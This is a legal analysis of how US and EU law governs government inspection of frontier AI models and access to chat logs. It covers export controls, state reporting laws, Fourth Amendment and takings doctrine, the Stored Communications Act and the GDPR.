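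The order gave officials no access, but the statute behind it includes inspection powers. Commerce may inspect the books and records of anyone subject to the Act, inspect or seize controlled items, and carry out inspections before granting a licence. These powers exist to enforce export rules, so they would suit an investigation into whether a developer had sent controlled weights abroad. It would be hard to read them as permission to remove a model's safeguards and test its ability to hack. Under *Barlow's*, officials would also normally need a warrant to enter a developer's offices.

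Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security weaknesses, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. None of these commitments provides for inspection. But Anthropic also announced that it would expand early access so that government partners could evaluate its models independently, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

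### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained or started to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public and outside testers may never see these models.

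California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Refusing to comply is therefore unlawful, but the law only requires developers to write and send documents. It gives no official a right to enter a building, question a model or see its weights.

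Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years. This makes it easier for the attorney general to investigate a developer suspected of lying, because the state can use its general subpoena powers to obtain the full version.

New York's RAISE Act works much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The department already examines banks, but the Act doesn't give the office a bank examiner's power to visit a company and inspect its records.

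### Bills in Congress

The clearest proposal for weight-level inspection is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, supply the model's code, training data, weights and design details. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying.

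The bill would settle whether the department has statutory authority, but not whether its demands are constitutional. A demand for existing files resembles a subpoena, which courts usually enforce if it is relevant and specific. But weights are far more valuable than payroll records, and a developer would argue that the department could learn enough by testing the model on the developer's own machines. The fines could also conflict with *Patel* if they started to accumulate before the developer had a chance to object.

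Other proposals deal mainly with who may restrict a model and which government makes the rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address its concerns, which include giving the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. A bipartisan discussion draft from June would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Depending on its final wording, such a law could remove state reporting duties without creating a federal right to inspect. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

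### Is the federal system licensing in practice?

The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models, as did a draft that leaked in May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) conclude in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the drafters anticipated the objection and tried to answer it in the text. Trump called off the signing of that draft about three hours before the ceremony, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised the industry's fear that voluntary review would become licensing. According to PBS, Trump said he didn't want to do anything to endanger America's lead. The final order is milder than the draft, which would have allowed a review of up to 90 days.

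Critics answer that the government's conduct matters more than the disclaimer. The Center for American Progress cites the order to Anthropic and what happened next at OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to, and told officials which partners were taking part. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. A company that needs the government's approval before selling its product is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

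This criticism also comes from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

The administration has a reasonable case. No company has to submit a model, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) observes that a developer can apparently release one even if officials still have concerns when the 30 days run out. The export controls lasted 18 days and responded to a specific weakness in models already on sale. Large developers may also welcome the framework. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" argues that the framework lets leading companies use the government's authority,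 help write the rules, and put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

The critics have the stronger argument about the few companies with the most capable closed models. The strongest evidence is the messages about cleared partners, which show officials approving who could receive a model. But this amounts to requiring a licence for release, which does not give officials the power to inspect a model. The government has shown that it can delay a model's release, but no public evidence shows that it has forced a developer to open its weights.

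### Consent as a way round the warrant

The Fourth Amendment allows a search without a warrant if the person in charge of the place or thing agrees to it, so voluntary testing avoids nearly all the law on administrative searches. If a court would accept the developer's consent as voluntary, the government doesn't need a neutral inspection plan or a statute that meets *Burger*'s conditions for closely regulated industries.

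In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), in which a passenger had agreed to a police search of a car, the Supreme Court held that judges must look at all the circumstances to decide whether consent was voluntary. People may consent without knowing that they have a right to refuse. But consent doesn't count if officials obtain it by claiming a power they don't have. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), officers told a suspect's grandmother that they had a warrant, and she let them in. The Court held that giving way to a claim of lawful authority was not consent.

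A developer that negotiates a testing agreement through its lawyers will find it much harder to claim that it was pressured into consenting. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed, in order to win business, to let the government inspect its accounts. The Court held that the contractor had given up any privacy claim against that inspection. By the same reasoning, an AI company that accepts testing to win a government contract or a place in the framework has probably consented, even if it would have preferred not to.

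The agreement also limits the search. Under *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), consent covers what a reasonable person would have understood it to cover. An agreement to let officials question a model would not let them copy its weights. A developer can generally withdraw its consent, but officials will still know what they have already learned, so a clause on copying and deletion may protect the developer better than the Constitution does. The developer's consent also doesn't necessarily waive its users' rights in their own conversations.

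Threats make it difficult to decide whether a company agreed to testing voluntarily. Officials may normally tell a company that they will use a power the law gives them, and a company that agrees to testing to avoid a justified export restriction has still made a choice, though a hard one. Threatening to use that power as punishment is different. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

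That ruling concerned a contract dispute, not model testing, but it would still help a developer argue that it had agreed to testing out of fear of unlawful retaliation. The Brennan Center thinks the dispute has shown the whole industry what may happen to companies that refuse. But a developer would need evidence linking the threat to its own consent, and few companies would risk suing the officials reviewing their next product.

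### When permission depends on inspection

If Congress created an open licensing system, the government could require inspection as a condition of releasing a model. But the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits such conditions. The government may not use a benefit it is free to refuse, such as a permit, to make someone give up a constitutional right it could not take directly.

Courts have applied the doctrine unevenly to searches. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), a mother in New York lost her welfare payments after she refused to let a caseworker visit her home. The Supreme Court upheld the home-visit requirement. It reasoned that the visit was not a search and would have been reasonable even if it were, partly because she could refuse it and lose only the benefit. In *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit rejected a rule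 that made welfare applicants consent to drug tests. It held that a signature on a compulsory form could not make an unreasonable search reasonable.

Land-use cases offer a more definite test. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would permit a couple to rebuild their beach house only if they let the public walk across their property. The Supreme Court held that such a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the reason for requiring a permit. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the burden must be roughly proportional to the effects of the project.

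The Court connected this test to inspections in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organisers the right to enter farms, and the Court held that this took the farmers' property without compensation. It added that governments should have little difficulty justifying reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or licence. The remark was about the taking of property, not unreasonable searches, but it is probably the best guide to how the present Court would view inspection as a condition of releasing a model.

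On that approach, the government could make a developer submit to tests for hacking or weapons-related abilities, because those dangers are the reason for requiring a licence. Requiring the developer to let the government retrain a copy of the model for a few days would probably be proportionate too, because some hidden abilities appear only under retraining. It would be harder to justify making the developer hand over its weights permanently. It would also be harder to justify requiring the developer to give the NSA access for its own intelligence work or to relax its limits on military use, since neither would make the release safer.

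The current arrangement protects a developer less than a formal licence would. The developer gets no written refusal to challenge in court, and the executive order creates no enforceable rights. The export statute also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, although courts can still hear constitutional claims.

### Trade secrets

A frontier developer has few intimate details to protect, so it may do better to argue that an inspection takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

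Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides in order to register them for sale. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it when considering other companies' products. The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted each piece:

- Before October 1972, the law contained no promise of secrecy, so the company could not reasonably expect any.
- From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
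- After that, the company knew that the agency might publish the data and chose to submit it anyway in return for permission to sell the pesticide.

The third period is the most helpful to an AI regulator. If Congress told developers in advance what inspectors could see and what the agency could publish, a developer applying for a licence would have little reason to expect more secrecy than the law offered.

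Later cases make that reasoning less secure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that growers who chose to sell raisins had accepted a duty to give up part of their crop. The Court replied that selling ordinary produce is not a special privilege, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that a chatbot is more like raisins than pesticides. The government would have a stronger reply for a model that can break into computer systems than for one that drafts emails.

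In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the full First Circuit held that a Massachusetts disclosure law was an unconstitutional taking, although the judges in the majority disagreed about why. The law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, and let the health department publish the lists if this might reduce risks to health. Publication would have destroyed the value of secret recipes, and the state offered nothing adequate in return. Federal law already required the companies to report ingredients, but without naming the brand or company, and officials had to keep the reports secret.

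Inspecting a model in confidence takes much less from the developer, because the secret keeps its value as long as rivals don't learn it. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such secrets without legal authority. But confidentiality doesn't answer every objection. Monsanto complained in part that the agency would use its data to assess competitors' products. A developer could make a similar complaint if officials used its methods to advise another company, or gave its unreleased model to a trusted partner that was also building models.

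The usual remedy for a taking is money, so a trade secrets claim would rarely stop an inspection in advance. If somebody then stole the weights from a government computer, the developer couldn't make them secret again, and the government could face a claim for the value of one of the most expensive pieces of software ever made.

The first big test of these arguments in AI is *xAI v. Bonta*, which concerns publication. California's AB 2013 makes developers post a summary of the data they used to train generative AI, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law while the case continued. The court thought xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that a summary would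 reveal them. xAI has appealed.

The ruling is preliminary, and a high-level summary reveals much less than an inspector would see. But the ruling suggests that a developer can't defeat a transparency rule just by calling everything about its training secret. A developer objecting to an inspection would likewise have to identify what inspectors might learn and how that information could reach a competitor.

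### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from having to express the government's message, and developers have used it to challenge reporting laws. The most lenient test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to add "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his terms, as long as the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and wasn't unduly burdensome. Some appeals courts have since applied this test to disclosures with other purposes, such as labels showing where meat comes from.

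Test scores, chip-hours and the date of a security breach are facts, but a judgement that a model poses a catastrophic risk is an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. SB 53 lowers the risk of a similar ruling by having developers describe their own safety plans, but a rule that dictated the conclusions would be easier to challenge in court.

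An inspector who tests the model directly doesn't require the developer to say anything. A developer might still argue that the weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses them. The argument is stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against a test of them, because a developer that has passed the test can still publish.

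A requirement to report confidentially to the government is also easier to defend under the First Amendment than a requirement to publish. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found it much less troubling to compel a report that only the Commission would read than to compel a statement to the public. Companies routinely file tax returns and safety records on the same understanding that only the government will read them.

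A disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the information stays confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The state promised to keep the assessments confidential, but the court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies form opinions about harmful content and pushed them to restrict it. An AI law would have much the same problem if it asked a developer to judge which political ideas its chatbot might spread, but would mostly avoid it by asking for confidential test results instead.

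A promise of confidentiality also protects a developer only if the agency keeps it. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep them secret. The charities had shown that nearly 2,000 confidential filings had appeared on the attorney general's public website. The case was about freedom of association, which a developer's test results don't involve. But a developer could use similar evidence of leaks to argue that inspectors should examine its secrets on its own premises, without taking a copy.

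## Laws that protect users' data

A developer whose own objections to an inspection are weak can still object on behalf of its users. It might claim that privacy law forbids it to open its systems. This is mostly wrong for model testing, because data privacy statutes protect information about people, and an inspector can test a model without seeing any. The claim is much closer to the truth for chat logs. American regulators face a harder obstacle to getting these logs than European regulators do, even though Europe has the broader privacy law.

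### Which AI services the Stored Communications Act covers

The Act dates from 1986 and covers two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages, and a remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that a chatbot company arguably does both, since it carries prompts and replies over the internet and keeps a history of them. No reported decision has settled the point. The panel described by Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots probably qualify, but warned that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated.

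A prompt may count as a communication even though no person receives it. Pell and Salgado (2026) argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that Congress defined the term broadly enough to cover data people upload for their own use. Pfefferkorn's comparison of prompts with search queries and web forms supports the same conclusion.

The comparison with websites could also hurt users. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and in *In re DoubleClick* (2001) a federal court in New York accepted that websites could give such consent for messages from their visitors. A chatbot company could argue that it is the recipient of every prompt. The company is probably better seen as processing prompts on the user's behalf, as an email company handles mail, but no court appears to have decided this for chatbots.

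Pell and Salgado's reading would also help a developer that keeps its weights on a rented cloud. Because the developer uploaded the weights for storage and processing, they might count as the contents of a communication, in which case the cloud company couldn't simply give them to an official who asked.

The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosure applies only to services offered to the public. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company did not offer a public service when it gave outside consultants accounts on its internal email system. A hospital that runs a chatbot for its own staff would be in a similar position, so the Act wouldn't stop it from showing an inspector the staff's conversations, although medical confidentiality rules might.

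A California ruling could remove many more services from the Stored Communications Act. The Act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the provider has no authority to use it for anything except storage and processing. Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial on a charge of murdering his brother, subpoenaed Snap and Meta for information from their services. In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act's limits did not apply to the two companies, because they could use customers' content for their own business. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, objected that the ruling upset a decades-old understanding of the law. According to Yamada, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*, the Wikimedia Foundation and others urged the California Supreme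 Court to reject the new reading.

A state court's reading of a federal statute does not bind federal courts. But if federal courts adopted this reading, a chatbot company that trained its models on customers' chats could lose the Act's protection for those chats, while a business customer whose contract forbade such training would keep that protection.

### What a provider may volunteer

The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* prohibits a covered provider from knowingly divulging the contents of stored communications to any person or entity, and from giving a "governmental entity" a record about a customer. A private auditor could therefore receive a list of accounts and the times they were active, but not the conversations, while a public official could receive neither unless an exception applied. A state couldn't lift these limits by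 ordering developers to show auditors their users' chats, because a federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law.

The rule on customer records also covers compute metrics. The Constitution probably doesn't protect data on how many chip-hours a named cloud customer used, but those data are still a record about a customer, so a cloud company that voluntarily gave them to CAISI could violate the Act.

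Consent is the most flexible exception. In *Meta Platforms v DC* (2023), the D.C. Court of Appeals let the District's attorney general use a subpoena to obtain public Facebook posts, because people who post publicly have consented to disclosure. The same rule would probably cover a chat that a user published through a public link. A subscriber to a remote computing service can also consent. A business that builds its own chatbot on a developer's model is the developer's subscriber, so it may be able to consent to the release of its customers' conversations.

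Other exceptions cover particular events. A provider can disclose contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. This exception would cover a user who seemed to be building a bomb, but not a general study of what people ask about explosives. A provider can also disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, for example by reporting prompts from someone trying to steal its model.

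A further exception lets a provider tell a law enforcement agency about an apparent crime, but only if it obtained the contents "inadvertently". Developers that scan chats for misuse would have trouble relying on this exception, because a scan designed to find crimes doesn't find them inadvertently. Congress wrote a separate exception for reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but has not written one for AI safety inspectors.

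Users can sue a provider that breaks these rules. The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000, but the Fourth Circuit requires users to prove actual damage first. A provider that relied in good faith on a warrant or a statute has a complete defence. The Act doesn't require courts to exclude evidence that officials obtained by violating it, as Perkins Coie notes, so users depend heavily on companies to refuse improper requests.

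### What needs a warrant

Officials can require disclosure through legal process. They can use a subpoena, including one that an agency issues itself under a statute, to get a customer's name, address, means of payment, connection times and IP addresses. They need a court order for most other records, and to get one they must present specific facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. They generally need a warrant for contents.

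Pell and Salgado explain that, under some interpretations of the Act, officials don't need a warrant for content that the user has already opened or that is more than 180 days old. A user sees a chatbot's reply as soon as it arrives, so the exception for opened content could cover almost an entire chat history. Best Lawyers notes that in *Warshak*, an email case, the Sixth Circuit held the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allows access to contents without a warrant. Officials therefore need a warrant for such content in the circuit's four states.

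Companies elsewhere have adopted the same standard. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI's policy is to release user content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions a subpoena, court order or warrant, but the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok. Pell and Salgado want Congress to require a warrant for all contents and to let courts exclude evidence obtained unlawfully.

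The Act refers to a criminal warrant, issued under the rules of criminal procedure. A regulator's administrative warrant of the *Camara* kind, which requires no suspicion of crime, doesn't qualify. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law but can't bring criminal charges, has already had this problem. In 2013 its chair, Mary Jo White, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Commission could not obtain criminal warrants and asked for another way to get emails from providers, but Congress has not created one.

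An AI safety agency would be in the same position. Under the statute's text, it could subpoena old or opened chats if it notified the users, but this is unconstitutional in the Sixth Circuit under *Warshak* and constitutionally doubtful elsewhere after *Chatrie*. Any new power Congress gave the agency to obtain chats would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment.

In the best counterexample, a federal court ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, for their copyright lawsuit. Robo Rhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence* says that OpenAI had offered only logs mentioning the publishers' work, and that the users had no chance to object. An agency suing a developer over the developer's own conduct would cite that order. The order is less useful to an inspector with no lawsuit,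 who can't use a court's power to make litigants exchange evidence.

### Regular reports: *Airbnb* and *Wheely*

Companies have twice used the Stored Communications Act to resist regular data demands from New York City. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of New York* (2019), two booking platforms challenged a law requiring monthly reports on short-term rentals. The judge blocked the law because it probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights, but their claim under the Act did not meet the standard for a preliminary injunction, according to the Data Protection Report. The city had told the platforms to get hosts' consent, which they could do by announcing that anyone who kept using the site agreed to the disclosure.

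Judge McMahon rejected Wheely's claim under the Act outright, Bloomberg Law reported. Wheely did not raise the Act in its appeal, so the Second Circuit is unlikely to revisit that holding. A government could cite the holding to defend regular reports on computing use, but it only weakly supports collecting chats, because the trip reports contain nothing that a passenger wrote.

### Exceptions in state privacy laws

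State privacy laws are a much smaller obstacle. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over the data that businesses hold about them, but it does not restrict a business's ability to comply with other laws, court orders, subpoenas, or civil, criminal or regulatory inquiries by federal, state or local authorities. Virginia's privacy law, which many other states have used as a model, has a similar exception.

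California also lets businesses help with a government agency's emergency request for data if somebody is at risk of death or serious injury. A senior official at the agency must approve the request, and the agency must believe in good faith that it could lawfully get the data without an emergency. The agency must also agree to apply for a court order within three days and to destroy the data if the court refuses.

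These exceptions clearly cover an inspection under a statute. It is less certain that they cover a friendly request from a body like CAISI, which isn't investigating anyone. They also don't override the federal ban on disclosing chats.

The state privacy agency that enforces the same California statute can audit businesses, and its regulations allow unannounced audits. A business can't cite the statute as a reason to keep the agency out.

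The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits state and local officials who want data from online services. They need a warrant for a criminal investigation, but can use a subpoena for other purposes if no other law forbids it. A state AI inspector could therefore satisfy this law with a civil subpoena and still be unable to get the chats under the federal Act. *Order Granting MTD* (2021) dismissed a case in which two scooter riders relied on the California law to challenge Los Angeles's collection of trip data. The Ninth Circuit later held that the statute did not give the riders a right to sue.

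### What the GDPR requires of an inspected company

Under the GDPR, a company can disclose personal data to an inspector if it has one of the lawful bases in Article 6 and discloses only the data necessary for the inspection. The Stored Communications Act, by contrast, bans disclosure and then lists exceptions.

Consent is rarely a practical legal basis for giving inspectors users' data. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and freely given, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. A company that receives a binding order would rely instead on its legal obligation to comply, which must come from EU or member state law. The inspection powers in the EU's AI Act could create such an obligation. The inspecting agency also needs a legal basis, and would normally rely on the public task that legislation has given it.

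A company that volunteers to help has a weaker case, because it would have to show a legitimate interest that its users' rights don't outweigh. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not in principle claim such an interest in sharing data with police to prevent crime, because that aim was unrelated to its business. An AI developer has a closer commercial interest in learning whether its own product is dangerous, so the ruling may not apply to voluntary testing. But a cautious developer would ask for a formal order before releasing any chats. Under American constitutional law, by contrast, a company's agreement avoids most of the legal difficulties.

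A large collection of chats will also contain sensitive data, such as a user's mention of an illness. Article 9 prohibits using information about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects unless a further condition applies. The condition most likely to apply to an inspection is a substantial public interest set out in law, with safeguards for the people concerned. The Court of Justice held in the *Meta* case that, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

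The company and the agency must also limit the data to what is necessary. The closest precedent is *SS SIA v. Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022). Latvia's tax authority had told an online advertising company to supply the phone numbers of people selling cars on its site and details of the cars, with new data every month. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR applied to the authority's demand. The authority could ask for data on many people, but only what it needed for a specific purpose, and for no longer than strictly necessary. An AI regulator that demanded every new chat indefinitely would have trouble meeting that standard.

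Article 23 is most likely to help an inspector who needs secrecy. Users normally have a right to know how a company uses their data, to see it and sometimes to object. Legislation can restrict those rights to protect national security, public security or other important public interests, and the Article expressly lists monitoring, inspection and regulatory functions. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the legislation must specify details such as its purpose, the types of data and the safeguards against abuse. An inspector can't create a restriction by marking a request confidential. Article 23 doesn't allow restrictions on Articles 6 and 9, so it can delay when users learn of an inspection but can't supply a missing legal basis.

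### Data protection authorities as inspectors

Article 58 of the GDPR gives national data protection authorities the power to inspect companies. They can audit a company, order it to provide information, and obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. They can also enter its premises and access its computing equipment, subject to the procedural rules of the EU or the member state. A company that denies them access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

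Data protection authorities can stop a company from using personal data. In March 2023, Italy's authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month.

To find out whether a model reveals private details about people, a data protection authority might query it, read its training records and examine its weights. A capability inspector would use much the same methods. A developer therefore can't argue that such access is inherently unacceptable under the GDPR. But the authority has these powers only for data protection. It couldn't use them to test whether a model can write malicious software, unless the answer was relevant to how safely the company handled personal data.

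### When weights count as personal data

The GDPR applies to a copy of the weights only if they contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store any, because training turns text into numerical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that authorities must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

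Under the Board's opinion, a developer can treat a model as anonymous only if it shows that two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by asking the model questions. The assessment covers every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant evidence includes how the developer filtered its training data and how well the model resisted attempts to extract that data.

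The Board's view fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A developer that trained a much larger model on text from the internet would find it hard to show that the risk of such extraction was insignificant.

Courts have disagreed in copyright cases about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. That month the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Neither court applied data protection law, but the Munich court's reasoning would support treating memorised personal details as data inside the weights.

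The answer may also depend on who holds the weights. In *EDPS v. SRB* (2025), an EU body had replaced people's names with codes before sending their comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The Court of Justice held that such data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject that change.

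This approach doesn't necessarily help an inspector. A regulator with white-box access and skilled staff can extract what a model has memorised more easily than an ordinary user can, so the weights may be more clearly personal data in the regulator's hands. California has reached a similar result through legislation, and since 2025 its privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

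If the weights are personal data, giving a regulator a copy is a disclosure that needs a lawful basis and must be necessary. This is easier to justify than disclosing chats, because the inspector is studying the model's abilities and does not need to learn about anyone in the training data. But if tests on the developer's own machines would work equally well, the regulator would struggle to show that it needed a copy. A regulator that kept a copy would also have to secure it and handle requests from people who believed the model contained information about them.

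### Sending data to a foreign inspector

The GDPR adds conditions when personal data leaves the EU. European authorities count remote access as a transfer, so an inspector in Washington who reads logs on a server in Dublin triggers these rules even without copying a file. An inspector who only sends the model invented questions usually doesn't trigger them, unless the model replies with somebody's personal details.

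The rules for sending personal data out of the EU depend on the destination. The European Commission has found that British law protects personal data adequately, and it renewed that decision in December 2025. A company can therefore send data to the UK AI Security Institute without special transfer arrangements, although it still needs a lawful basis for the disclosure. The EU's equivalent arrangement with the United States covers companies that sign up to it, not federal agencies. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an American agency's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, the company would need another ground for the transfer, such as an important public interest that European law recognises. That ground suits occasional disclosures better than regular ones.

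Since 2018, the US Stored Communications Act has required providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. Congress acknowledged at the time that foreign law might forbid disclosures the Act required.

The Act lets American providers disclose the contents of chats when a foreign government orders it under an approved agreement with the United States. Those agreements cover serious crime, not safety testing, so a British inspector couldn't use them to get chats. Usage records are easier to share. The Act bans providers from giving customer records to a "governmental entity", but that term covers only American bodies, so a developer could apparently give the UK institute records that it couldn't volunteer to CAISI.

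### An example: one company, two requests

Suppose a developer has users in California and Ireland, and the United States and the EU have each given an AI safety agency statutory power to inspect models and demand relevant records. Each agency asks for the weights of a new model and permission to test it. Each also asks for a million chat logs to find out how often the previous model helped people plan cyberattacks.

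| | Weights and test access | A million chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Stored Communications Act doesn't protect the developer's own model, and state privacy laws allow for regulatory inquiries | The Act forbids voluntary disclosure, and a civil agency can't get the criminal warrant it requires |
| European Union | The developer can rely on its legal obligation, but may have to treat the weights as personal data | The agency needs a clear law, safeguards for sensitive data and a good reason for wanting so many chats |

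The developer has no strong data privacy argument against the first request in either America or Europe. In America, the Act forbids only knowing disclosure, and a developer would rarely know which chats its model could repeat. This weakens the argument a user might make that handing over weights trained on their chats divulged those chats. In Europe, the developer could meet most concerns by having the inspectors run their tests on the developer's computers.

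Removing names wouldn't solve the legal problem with the second request in the United States, because the text of a chat is still the contents of a communication. It might not be enough in Europe either, since people mention their names, employers and illnesses in their chats.

The European agency would also have to explain why it needed a million chats. If it checks $n$ randomly chosen chats and finds no case of misuse, it can be 95% confident that the true rate $p$ is below the value at which

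$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or about} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

The agency could rule out a rate of harmful conversations above 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 chats, or above about 1 in 333,000 with a million. But a rate just below the lower limit would still mean about 3,000 harmful conversations in every billion. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare and serious misuse, however many people's chats the agency collects.

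A search on the developer's own servers would work better. The agency could approve a program that looked for signs of cyberattacks, read the chats that the program flagged, and check a few thousand unflagged chats to see what the program had missed. Far fewer people's conversations would reach the agency, which would make the request much easier to defend under the GDPR.

The American agency could use only part of this plan. The developer could search its own records and report how many chats it had flagged, because a total doesn't reveal what a conversation contained or who the customer was. But the agency couldn't read the flagged chats. If the chats suggested a crime, the agency would have to refer the matter to criminal investigators, who could apply for a warrant for the accounts involved.

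## Inspection powers in Europe and the privacy of business premises

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what the European Commission may demand from developers of AI models, so officials don't have to stretch an older statute to cover AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse its demands. A developer can still object that a particular demand violates its right to privacy. The case law on that objection comes mostly from tax audits and surprise inspections of companies suspected of breaking competition law.

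### Requests for information

The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. The rules cover every developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because they apply to the developer rather than the owner of the computer, a hospital that only runs a licensed model doesn't have to give the AI Office access to it under these rules.

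Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

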